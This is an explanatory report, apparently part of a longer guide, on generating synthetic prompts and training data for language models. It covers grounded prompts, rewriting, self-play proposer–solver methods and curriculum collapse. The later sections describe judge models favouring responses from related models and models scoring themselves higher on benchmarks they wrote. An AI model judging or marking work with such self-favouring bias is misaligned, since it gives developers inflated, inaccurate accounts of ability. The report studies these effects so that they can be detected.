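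Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, have a model imagine a user for each document before it writes an instruction, a method they call attributed grounding. They began with 29,000 demanding instructions from existing conversation datasets. For each one, they found a related web page, and a model imagined who might have read the page and why that reader would send the instruction. These examples then guided a model as it invented a user and a motive for each new web page and wrote what that user would ask.

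To test grounding, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 100,000 instructions of each kind.

| Training instructions | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded, with extra pages on mathematics and code | 15.63% | 58.30% |
| Grounded, without the extra pages | 15.50% | 50.34% |
| Not grounded, similar instructions as examples | 10.85% | 45.26% |
| Not grounded, random instructions as examples | 10.64% | 43.77% |

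The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 wrote the ungrounded instructions, while the 8-billion-parameter version wrote the situations for the grounded ones, so a stronger generator can't explain the grounded instructions' advantage. On school mathematics, more than half the gain came from the choice of extra documents, so a developer who grounds prompts in web pages still has to decide which pages to use.

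Grounding prompts in documents does much less to vary the way users write. In one of the printed examples, the model starts from a paper on thyroid samples, invents a medical researcher and writes a single, carefully organised question of 51 words. Zhu and colleagues also discard instructions that score below 3 out of 7 for qualities such as specificity and technical accuracy, because low-scoring instructions tend to be unclear. Like the quality filters described earlier, this one could remove frightened tenants' messages.

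Rewriting real messages keeps more of their original form. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, have a model change each item in a dataset just enough to remove unwanted content such as private details or abuse. In their notation, h(y) is 1 if text y meets the requirement, and Δ(x, y) is the distance between the original x and the new version y. The aim is to find:

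a text y with h(y) = 1 and the smallest possible Δ(x, y)

The researchers took 100,000 pairs of messages from a notoriously offensive 4chan discussion board and had Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite them without the toxic content. For comparison, they had the same model write 100,000 conversations without source text. They then measured ROUGE-2, the overlap in two-word sequences between pairs of texts, on 10,000 examples from each set.

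| Dataset | Average ROUGE-2 overlap |
|---|---|
| Raw messages | 0.0037 |
| Rewritten messages | 0.0038 |
| Freely generated conversations | 0.012 |

All three values are low because two random messages rarely share a phrase, but the freely generated conversations overlapped about three times as much as the others. A map of the embeddings also showed several dense clusters in the freely generated set and none in the raw or rewritten sets. The rewritten messages kept nearly all of the original variety by this measure. However, the sets differ in subject as well as method, and a different instruction might have produced more varied free conversations. The texts were also discussion posts, and the study did not use them as training prompts for an assistant.

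For the housing organisation, rewriting could make the 2,000 logged requests usable without exposing the tenants. The method removed 99% of the private details in test sentences, compared with 53% for a commercial detection service. If each request contained three such details, about 60 would still remain at that rate, so somebody would have to check the results. Rewriting very large datasets can also take a lot of computation, at worst about a third as much as training on the same data, although a smaller fine-tuned model can do the work with less.

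Rewriting also preserves the gaps in the original records. The organisation would still have only about 20 requests involving threats, and none from tenants who never thought of contacting it. The model may tidy the writing as it removes names, so it needs instructions to keep spelling mistakes and not to fill in missing facts.

### Several generators

Models share many tendencies, so using more than one generator may fill only some of the gaps. In the comparison of simulated users described earlier, choosing at random between two of the best simulators brought the results only slightly closer to those from real users.

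Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, studied how using several sources of answers affects fine-tuning. They kept the human-written prompts of Dolly, a public dataset, and took the answers from people, from one Llama 3.1 model, or from four models of similar size made by different companies. They then fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on each set and used the original Llama models to measure the perplexity of the fine-tuned models' responses. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and a value of 1 means that the model predicts every word with certainty.

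| Source of the answers in training | Perplexity, 8-billion-parameter model | Perplexity, 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One model | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Schaffelder and Gatt found that training on one model's answers made responses more predictable, and that using four sources reversed this. But moving from one source to four closed only about 9% of the gap between one source and human answers. Models trained on several sources also predicted human text better than models trained on one.

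Every single-source set came from the Llama family, as did the models being trained. The mixed sets therefore differed both in having more sources and in including text from unrelated models, so training on answers from one unrelated model might have had a similar effect. The study also provides little evidence about prompt generation, because all the models answered the same human-written prompts. Four generators could give more varied answers to those prompts and still all fail to write a prompt about a landlord's threats.

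### A grid for the tenant assistant

The housing organisation can combine several of these methods in a grid. Its staff choose the dimensions and their values, and a program uses the generator to write a set number of prompts for each combination.

| Dimension | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | repairs; rent and deposits; eviction; threats to safety | 4 |
| Situation | private tenant; council tenant; lodger; student in a shared house; family in temporary housing | 5 |
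| Tone | calm; terse; angry; frightened; apologetic | 5 |
| Information | complete; an important fact missing | 2 |

This gives 4 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 200 cells, or 50 cells per topic. Dividing 10,000 prompts evenly puts 50 prompts in each cell, but a quarter of the prompts then concern threats, which make up 1% of real requests. Matching the real shares would leave only two prompts in each threat cell. A compromise is to set a minimum of 20 prompts per cell and divide the rest roughly in proportion to real use.

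| Topic | Prompts per cell, even division | Prompts per cell, real shares | Prompts per cell, minimum of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 50 | 120 | 106 |
| Rent and deposits | 50 | 60 | 54 |
| Eviction | 50 | 18 | 20 |
| Threats to safety | 50 | 2 | 20 |

Under the compromise, the set has 1,000 prompts about threats instead of one. The program should also vary the details of prompts in the same cell so that they aren't near copies, perhaps by drawing those details from rewritten requests. Staff should check that the prompts fit their cells, because a generator told to omit an important fact may include it anyway.

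Adding dimensions would make the grid more precise but quickly reduce the number of prompts in each cell. Five levels of English fluency, for example, would bring the grid to 1,000 cells, with an average of ten prompts each. Some combinations would also be rare in practice or absurd, and dividing the prompts evenly would give them as many as the common ones.

The grid also depends on what its author remembered. All five situations describe people with their own right to live in the home. Suppose a woman lives with a partner who is the only named tenant. He has begun to threaten her, and she writes to ask whether she can change the lock on the front door. No cell covers her situation, and an assistant trained on prompts from this grid might well treat her message as a question about repairs. Adding her situation would create 40 new cells, but no one could tell from the existing counts that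 it is missing, because all 200 cells are full. A member of staff could find the gap by trying to place the logged requests in the grid and reading those that don't fit, but only if someone in her position has already written to the organisation.

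## Generating prompts at the edge of the model's ability

A grid of topics and tones makes prompts more varied, but it doesn't adjust them to what the target model can already do. A model learns little from reinforcement learning on prompts that it always or never answers correctly. Proposer–solver training, also known as self-play, therefore trains both the model that writes the problems (the proposer) and the model that tries to solve them (the solver). The proposer gets the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time, so the problems should become harder as the solver improves. The reward doesn't depend on whether real users would ask such questions, and in practice proposers tend to settle on a few types of problem that are rewarded highly.

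### R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of one base model, one as the proposer and the other as the solver. The proposer gets no seed prompts. Its instruction is to write a new competition problem, from any field of mathematics, that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

While the proposer trains, the solver stays fixed and answers each new question ten times. Let s be the share of its answers that match the commonest one. The question earns:

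uncertainty reward = 1 − 2 · |s − ½|

This reward is 0 if all ten answers agree and 1 if exactly five do. Some later papers write it as min(s, 1 − s), which favours the same questions but is half as large. A question then earns 0.1 if 9 of its 10 answers agree and 0.5 if 5 do.

The program also penalizes repetition. It clusters similar questions in the same batch using BLEU, the word-overlap score behind self-BLEU, and lowers each question's reward by its cluster's share of the batch. A question in a cluster of 4 within a batch of 16 therefore loses 0.25. The reward can't fall below zero.

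| Answers that agree | Repetition | Using min(s, 1 − s) | Using R-Zero's own formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | before any penalty | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 of 10 | cluster of 4 in 16 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 9 of 10 | before any penalty | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 9 of 10 | cluster of 4 in 16 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is the same size in both versions, so it removes half of the best possible reward in the halved version but only a quarter in R-Zero's.

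The target is one half because of how the solver learns. The algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for the same question, so a question is most useful when the rewards vary. If the solver succeeds with probability p, a right-or-wrong reward has a variance of p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9. But p is the chance of a correct answer, while s measures only how often answers agree. Answers may also disagree because a question is unclear.

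After five training steps, the proposer writes 8,000 questions and the solver again answers each one ten times. The program keeps the questions on which three to seven answers agree. It treats the most common answer to each question as correct without checking it, and this answer is called the pseudo-label. Pseudo-labels are often wrong, as the next section discusses. The solver trains for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 for each response that matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise, and then a new round begins.

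Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on questions from an untrained proposer. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds of the full method.

| Model | Before training | Untrained proposer | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.57% | 45.01% | 49.93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.64% | 52.10% | 53.72% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64% | 27.51% | 29.32% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41% | 36.98% | 38.52% |

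Training the proposer helped every model, but not always by much. For Qwen3-8B, about two thirds of the gain came from questions written by the untrained proposer. In a separate test on the 4B model, removing the repetition penalty lowered the full method's average from 49.07% to 45.76%, and removing the difficulty filter instead lowered it to 47.35%.

Training on the generated questions worked nearly as well as training on human ones. The 4B model averaged 50.6% across the same seven benchmarks after training on a human-labelled mathematics set, and 51.0% after training on a mix of both sources. Running R-Zero first and then training on the labelled data improved the score by 2.35 points over training on the labelled data alone. The generated questions therefore added something the human set lacked, or at least gave the model a better starting point for learning from it.

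### Checking answers by running code

Programming tasks make it possible to replace agreement with an actual check. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model acts as both proposer and solver, and every task involves a program, its input and its output. The solver has to do one of the following:

- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that makes the program produce a given output
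- write a program that fits some examples of inputs and outputs, with a short description to guide it.

The proposer might write a program that doubles a number and adds 3, with 5 as the input. Python runs it and returns 13. The solver might have to predict the output or find an input that produces 13. Python also rejects programs that crash, use restricted packages or give different results when run twice. When the solver has to write a program, it gets only half the examples, and its program must also work on the hidden half.

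In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average success rate, or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. This rule gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver manages at least once, although the paper describes it as favouring moderate difficulty. *R-Zero* could not safely use the same rule, because very low agreement among the solver's answers may mean that a question has no clear answer. *Absolute Zero* avoids this problem by first running each task in Python to confirm that it has an answer.

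Training on these tasks raised the coding average of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder from 56.6% to 61.6% and its mathematics average from 23.9% to 39.1%, although none of the tasks came from a mathematics collection. Its combined average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems, but several models trained on curated mathematics scored higher on mathematics, up to 45.8%. Larger models gained more. A 3B model improved by 5.7 points and a 14B model by 13.2. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on a curated mathematics set.

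*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) judges arithmetic and algebra answers by whether they agree with each other, and programs by tests that the proposer writes. It starts from only one prompt, which names a topic. In arithmetic and algebra, the proposer earns a reward of 1 for any question on which the solver's answers are neither all the same nor all different. The following table compares the three rules for a solver that makes ten attempts. The first column counts matching answers for R-Zero and *Self-Questioning Language Models*, and correct answers for *Absolute Zero*.

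| Matching or correct answers | R-Zero, before the penalty | *Absolute Zero* | *Self-Questioning Language Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

The looser rule still led to harder problems. In the arithmetic experiment, the proposer began with sums such as 563 + 247 − 189 and after 20 steps was writing expressions with brackets, division and powers. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. When it was rewarded only for the correct answer format, it scored 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on equations, so most of the improvement on equations may have come from learning the format rather than from getting better at solving them.

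Chen and colleagues also found that 6,400 questions written in advance were less diverse than questions written during training, which is a reason to keep generating questions as the solver changes. But each experiment stayed within one narrow topic, and the range of questions shrank in longer runs of R-Zero.

### How the supply of questions narrows

R-Zero's repetition penalty only weakly rewards the proposer for writing many kinds of question. If a batch divides equally among m templates, each question loses 1/m. For a question that splits the solver's answers evenly, going from ten templates to a hundred raises the reward only from 0.90 to 0.99. Average distance is a poor measure of diversity for the same reason, since it also levels off as the number of templates grows. The penalty also applies only within a batch, so the proposer can reuse the same ten templates in every later batch.

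A heavier penalty on repetition would favor using more templates. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), which doesn't train the proposer, gives repetition a weight of ten instead of one. At that weight, ten equally common templates would earn 0 and a hundred would earn 0.90. But like Self-Instruct's filter, the penalty compares wording, so it misses content repeated in different words. A question about 35 chickens and rabbits with 94 legs shares few words with one about 35 motorcycles and cars with 94 wheels, yet both require solving x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94.

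Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, measured both problems in R-Zero. As training went on, new questions became more similar to those from earlier rounds, and the questions within each round came to require more similar reasoning. The batch penalty fell over the same period, which would normally suggest growing variety. GPT-4o compared new questions with the three most similar earlier ones and classified 71% of them as repeats at first, rising to 84%.

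Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that the damage happened early. They tracked word overlap, similarity of meaning and epiplexity, which estimates how much learnable structure a set of questions contains. They calculated epiplexity by training a model on the questions in sequence and recording how well it predicted each new one. Repetitive questions score low because the model soon has nothing more to learn from them, and random text scores low because it has no pattern to learn.

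Nearly all of the functional collapse, meaning the loss of useful training content, occurred between rounds 1 and 2. The solver's average agreement on new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8B model. Most questions had therefore become too easy to pass the filter, which rejects those with agreement above 0.7. Epiplexity and the Vendi score levelled off at the same point. Self-BLEU and the share of questions whose embeddings were far from those of all earlier questions stayed flat throughout, so a developer watching only those two measures would have missed the collapse.

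Huang and colleagues reported that R-Zero's questions became harder with each round. This is compatible with Dineen and colleagues' finding, because Huang and colleagues tested only questions that had passed the difficulty filter. By the final round of Dineen and colleagues' run, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's questions fell within the required range.

Solvers also get worse eventually, but studies disagree about how much. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a 0.6B model peaked after one round and a 4B model after three. Li and colleagues report that R-Zero's average on Qwen3-4B fell from 49.1% after round 3 to 42.9% after round 5, close to its starting score. In Dineen and colleagues' version, the same model was still 8.2 points above its starting score after five rounds. They trained the solver to match the proposer's stated answer instead of the majority answer, and they used a different test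 procedure. Either difference could explain the discrepancy.

### Remembering earlier questions

*R-Diverse* changes both what the penalty compares and how far back it looks. A code model translates each question into a short Python solution with neutral variable names, and a second model turns this code into an embedding. The chicken and motorcycle problems would then look nearly identical. The program stores the embeddings of all questions that pass the difficulty filter and compares each new question with the whole collection. Let a be its highest similarity to any stored question and b its average similarity to all of them. The question loses:

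memory penalty = ½ · max(0, a − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, b − 0.25)

A question with a = 0.9 and b = 0.35 would lose ½ · 0.4 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.25. The first term penalizes copies of a single earlier question, and the second penalizes questions from a heavily used area. Stored questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set, to keep it from forgetting earlier skills.

| Model | Base | R-Zero | *R-Diverse*, three rounds | *R-Diverse*, five rounds |
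|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.58% | 49.07% | 50.68% | 52.59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.18% | 54.69% | 55.40% | 56.46% |

These figures are again averages on seven mathematics benchmarks. After three rounds, *R-Diverse* led R-Zero by 1.6 points for the 4B model and 0.7 for the 8B model. More than half of the final lead came from two further rounds, during which *R-Diverse* kept improving while R-Zero declined. The 4B model averaged 49.62% without the memory component and 50.50% without the comparison by code.

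Repetition also fell on Li and colleagues' similarity measure, but this is weak evidence because the method trains the proposer to lower its score on that measure. GPT-4o's judgements are more independent. The share of questions it judged to be repeats fell from 59% to 53%, so most of the improved proposer's questions still resembled old ones.

### Blocking part of the vocabulary

Dineen and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and restrict the words the proposer can use. For each batch, they block a random selection of tokens, except those needed for formatting. The proposer can't rely on one phrasing because some of its usual words will be blocked, and it can't learn fixed substitutes because the selection changes with each batch. Raising the temperature was not a workable alternative because, at 1.5 or above, the proposer could no longer produce enough valid questions to fill a batch.

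The table gives averages on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero | 15% of tokens blocked | 25% of tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.1% | 38.3% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.9% | 39.4% | 41.1% | 43.8% |

Blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised the 8B model's score by 4.4 points and lowered the 4B model's by 1.8. Dineen and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to express an idea when its usual words are blocked. The size of the 8B gain is uncertain because more than four fifths of it came from three small competition tests, one of which had a standard error of 7.7 points for the R-Zero model.

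A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the questions themselves had improved. The researchers took the final questions from the 8B runs, kept those whose answers an outside model could confirm, and used them to train a fresh 4B model. The 4B model averaged 41.3% when trained on questions written with 25% of tokens blocked, compared with 38.2% when trained on ordinary R-Zero questions. A 4B model can evidently learn from these questions even though it writes worse ones under the same restriction.

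A stronger proposer did not make up for a lack of variety. Pairing an 8B proposer with a 4B solver gave 38.8%, about the same as using two 4B models, and blocking tokens in this setup lowered the average by 1.4 points.

### Guidance from outside the loop

A proposer can also earn more for questions in neglected areas, if the developer has a map of the subject. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, builds one from the training problems of MATH, a human-written collection. An embedding model places the problems in 128 clusters, and the program counts how often the proposer visits each cluster, carrying the counts over from one round to the next. If n is a cluster's count and n̄ the average count, a question in that cluster earns:

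reward = difficulty score · (1 + 5 · e^(−n/n̄))

The difficulty score peaks when 75% of the solver's answers agree and is zero below 50% or above 90%. It is multiplied by a second factor, which is 6 for a cluster the proposer has never visited, 2.8 for one with an average count and 1.2 for one with three times the average. An impossible question therefore scores zero, even if its subject is unusual.

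The method beat R-Zero by 3.98 points on AMC and 3.68 on Minerva, both mathematics tests, and scored highest of the methods compared on six of seven benchmarks. Mishra also starts each round's proposer from the latest solver instead of the previous proposer, which may account for some of the gain. The approach is close to measuring coverage with MATH as the reference set, so a subject missing from MATH has no cluster of its own.

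Documents can supply subjects directly. In SPICE, a self-play method from 2025, the proposer writes questions from retrieved passages, and the solver's results control how difficult the questions are. R-Few, introduced in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), shows the proposer a few human-labelled examples. Mishra argues that these examples pull the questions towards the topics their authors chose. That could help if the authors chose those topics to match real use.

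*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver's own mistakes. In its method, DiagEvo, a separate model compares a failed attempt with one that reached the majority answer and describes the earliest difference between them in general terms. In one case, the solver had to find x from log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. The algebra gives two solutions, but only one is valid because the second logarithm requires x > 5. The failed attempt did not check this, so DiagEvo recorded the cause as a missing check after an algebraic step.

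The proposer then writes new questions that test the recorded causes, favoring the most frequent ones. It also writes some questions without targeting a recorded cause, because mistakes on subjects it has never asked about can't enter the record. When the solver's answers to questions about a cause agree at least 70% of the time on average, the program stops targeting that cause unless the mistake returns. One later question was to solve √(x + 6) = x. The solver had earlier accepted both 3 and −2, but after more training it checked them and rejected −2.

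DiagEvo also filters out questions whose top two answers get similar numbers of votes. It keeps a question only if the most common answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the next, so a split of five to three passes but five to four does not.

Wei and colleagues compared these methods on five mathematics benchmarks. They ran R-Zero themselves but took the scores for SPICE and R-Few from another paper that used the same test procedure.

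| Method | Source of guidance | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 53.0% | 63.4% |
| R-Zero | solver agreement | 60.6% | 67.8% |
| SPICE | documents | 63.6% | 67.9% |
| R-Few | human examples | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| DiagEvo | recorded causes of error | 68.3% | 72.3% |

Documents raised the smaller model's score by 3 points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. DiagEvo's lead over R-Zero comes partly from its stricter filter. With the same filter and no recorded causes, the 8B model reached 69.5%, so the causes and how DiagEvo used them account for about 2.8 of the 4.5 points.

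DiagEvo delayed the decline without preventing it. The 8B model's average peaked in round 5 and fell to 71.4% by round 7. Training needed no human questions, but the researchers used 600 labelled ones to choose when to stop and to tune the method. The reported 72.3% comes from the version that did best on those questions.

### Comparing the reported gains

All these results come from researchers testing their own methods, and the scores are hard to compare between studies. Even the starting model's score varies widely. The table shows the scores three studies report for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, before and after R-Zero training.

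| Study | Before training | After R-Zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 87.8% | 92.1% | 4.3 points |
| Wei and colleagues | 72.4% | 90.1% | 17.7 points |
| Dineen and colleagues | 63.5% | 85.2% | 21.7 points |

Different instructions, sampling settings or scoring could lower a base model's initial score without changing its mathematical ability. Part of a large gain may then come from learning to answer in the expected form, as with Self-Instruct. Comparisons between methods within one study are more reliable, provided the researchers put as much effort into the rival methods as into their own.

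None of the solvers in these experiments had more than 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to decline later under R-Zero and gained more from *Absolute Zero*, but neither trend shows what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger. Dineen and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from self-play in a small model that was already instruction-trained, as the models developers want to improve usually are.

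### Beyond mathematics

Mathematics suits proposer–solver training because a program can check whether two final answers match. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero is hard to apply to dialogue or creative writing, which have no single correct answer. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge model to score responses. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer to write checkable questions for agents that search for information. It notes that earlier methods often did poorly on open-domain questions because they lacked diverse data and tools.

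Uncertainty may also be the wrong target for some skills. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out that a solver's confusion about an image does not show whether the question would teach the solver to use a tool. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. This could reveal errors that one version makes consistently, but versions with the same training history may make the same error.

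The tenant assistant would run into several of these difficulties. Suppose a tenant asks whether she has to leave by Friday but doesn't say what kind of tenancy she has. The solver might answer yes five times out of ten and no the other five, which would earn the proposer the highest reward. Training would then push the solver towards one of the two guesses, when it should have asked about the tenancy. If all ten answers gave the same dangerous advice to a tenant whose partner was threatening her, the proposer would get no reward for the question and would learn to stop asking it.

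## When one model writes, answers and marks the questions

A program that counts agreement gives the same score to a solver that always answers a question correctly and one that always gives the same wrong answer. Similar problems arise whenever one model does several jobs. Training data are self-confirming when their prompts, answers or tests come from one model, or a group of closely related ones, so that the model's or group's errors count as successes.

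Two numbers describe how well a check on answers works. Let t be the probability that it accepts a correct answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Among the accepted answers:

odds of being correct = odds before the check × t / f

Suppose the tenant assistant answers 60% of questions correctly, and housing advisers accept 95% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. They then accept 61% of all its answers, and 93% of those are correct. If the assistant marks its own work and repeats most of its mistakes in marking, the share of wrong answers it accepts might rise to 90%. It would then accept 93% of all its answers, and only 61% of those would be correct. A judge's record on other models' errors is little help in estimating this share, because the judge may catch most of those errors and still accept its own.

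Narrowness and self-confirmation are separate problems. Ten thousand repair requests with answers from a housing lawyer are narrow, but the answers are right. A set that fills every cell of the tenant grid is still self-confirming if the generator also writes and marks the answers, and adding more kinds of request would only spread the generator's errors over more subjects. Measures of coverage and diversity can't reveal this problem because they compare only the prompts.

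### Questions the generator can already answer

A generator that writes both a question and its answer tends to write questions it can answer. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found signs of this in translation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in Bemba and Aymara, languages in which the models are weak, for translation into English. A separate model scored the translations, and a lower score meant a better translation.

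When Gemini wrote only the Bemba text, the score was 8.49 (lower is better). When it wrote the text and an English version together, the score improved to 2.73. The same change improved GPT-4.1's score from 5.33 to 4.76 and Claude's from 4.07 to 3.89, and all three models also improved in Aymara. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models avoid texts they can't translate well, but these scores don't rule out that the texts were also easier for any translator.

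When one model writes, answers and marks the questions, every answer may be correct, but the set omits what is difficult for the model, so a high score overstates the model's ability. For example, a model that knows little about lodgers' rights might write few questions about lodgers, and good results on everything else would hide the gap. Proposer–solver training works against this tendency only when the solver's answers vary.

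### The commonest answer as the label

Suppose a tenant is two months behind with her rent and asks whether her landlord may change the locks, and the law requires him to get a court order first. The solver wrongly answers yes in seven of ten attempts and gives the correct answer in the other three. Agreement is 0.7, so the question passes both the filter of 0.3 to 0.8 that *R-Diverse* gives as an example and R-Zero's slightly stricter one, and the wrong answer becomes the pseudo-label.

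R-Zero's algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If the attempts made in training split the same way, the average reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.46. Each wrong attempt gets an advantage of +0.65 and each correct one gets −1.53, so training makes the wrong answer more common. Once nine attempts in ten agree on the wrong answer, the filter removes the question from training as too easy, and the model keeps the error. The proposer's reward for asking the question, before any repetition penalty, also falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

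Voting helps when the correct answer is the one the solver gives most often. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the program breaks ties at random. If the solver is right in 60% of attempts, the majority of ten attempts is right 73% of the time, but this falls to 27% if the solver is right in 40% of attempts.

On a sample of first-round questions, Huang and colleagues found that 79.0% of R-Zero's pseudo-labels were correct, compared with 48.0% of the untrained model's individual answers. They counted an answer as correct if it matched GPT-4o's. The labels became less reliable as the questions became harder. The table shows the labels' accuracy for Qwen3-4B and the solver's average on mathematics benchmarks, which was 42.58% before training.

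| Round | Correct labels, by GPT-4o's answers | Correct labels, by Gemini's answers | Solver's benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.06% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.44% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.12% |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 46.52% |

Accuracies measured against the two reference models differ by 8 to 14 points. The samples differed in size, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A model used as an answer key evidently needs checking too.

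Huang and colleagues also tried having a single model write and solve the questions, instead of two copies trained separately. Label accuracy fell from 63.4% in the first round to 32.6% in the third, and the solver's score also declined after the first round. They suggest that a model becomes overconfident when it solves its own questions. Training one set of parameters for two tasks could also have hurt performance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overconfidence.

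Wrong labels don't fully explain why R-Zero's solvers eventually decline. The 4B model reached its best score in a round where fewer than half its labels were correct, judged by Gemini's answers, while a 0.6B model began to decline after a round where 70.6% were correct. Label accuracy in each round was similar for all model sizes, probably because each proposer adjusts its questions to its own solver. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss of variety from training only on generated data also contributes.

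### Judges that favour related models

Where answers can't be compared automatically, developers often use a judge model. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each respond to the same 30,000 prompts from a public collection. They trained a separate copy of a smaller model, the student, on each set of responses. Each large model then judged the students against one another.

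The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under the two teachers in the comparison, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o's student won 60% of contests when GPT-4o judged and 40% when Gemini judged, its average would be 50%. The excess would be 10 points, which is 20% of the average, so the leakage score would be 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero shows only that the two judges agree about the students, so it would not detect a preference that both judges share but people don't.

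Li and colleagues then used the GPT and Gemini families to vary how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's responses, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's responses, same prompts | 19.3% |
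| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' responses. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students' responses apart was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The students had therefore acquired recognisable habits from their teachers. In a later test, another model rewrote the responses to remove stylistic features, which cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Style thus seems to explain much of the bias, although the rewriting may have changed other things too.

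Removing the judge doesn't remove the problem. Some developers take one response from a large model and one from a small model, and label the large model's response as better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why this can teach style instead of quality. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share a of its responses and the smaller model in a share b. A classifier that sees only this feature can predict the label with accuracy:

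½ + ½ · |a − b|

If the model whose responses are labelled "better" uses bullet points in 70% of them and the other model does so in 30%, bullet points alone predict the "better" response 70% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't change that figure. Training OLMo2-1B on responses from many models, ranked by a judge, raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on responses from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The judge may account for part of that difference, but Curci and colleagues found that generating responses with more models, without a judge, also helped most of the models they tested.

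### Tests from the same generator

A generator's errors can also enter the test set. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks, then tested every model on all of them. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of all seven, so that an easy benchmark would not make every model look better. By this measure, models scored an average of 0.103 higher on their own benchmarks than on human-written ones in mathematics, and 0.058 higher in language understanding. A model that matched the group average on a human-written mathematics test would typically appear about 10% better than average on one it wrote itself.

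The researchers estimated the effects of three causes separately. For example, to measure the effect of wrong answer keys, they kept the human-written questions and had each model supply the key.

| Source of the bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Choice of questions | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Style of the questions | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |

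The three estimates add up to more than the total bias, so they overlap. Wrong answer keys were clearly the largest cause, which suggests that models often make the same mistake when writing the key and when taking the test. The estimate for the choice of questions is less certain, because the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators.

Bias can arise even without an answer key. In Xu and colleagues' translation study, each of the three models ranked its own translations first when it wrote the texts and judged the translations. The table shows how many places higher, on average, each model ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests when translating from four languages into English.

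| Model | Wrote the texts, separate scoring model | Wrote the texts and judged the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.124 | 0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.239 | 0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.093 | 0.550 |

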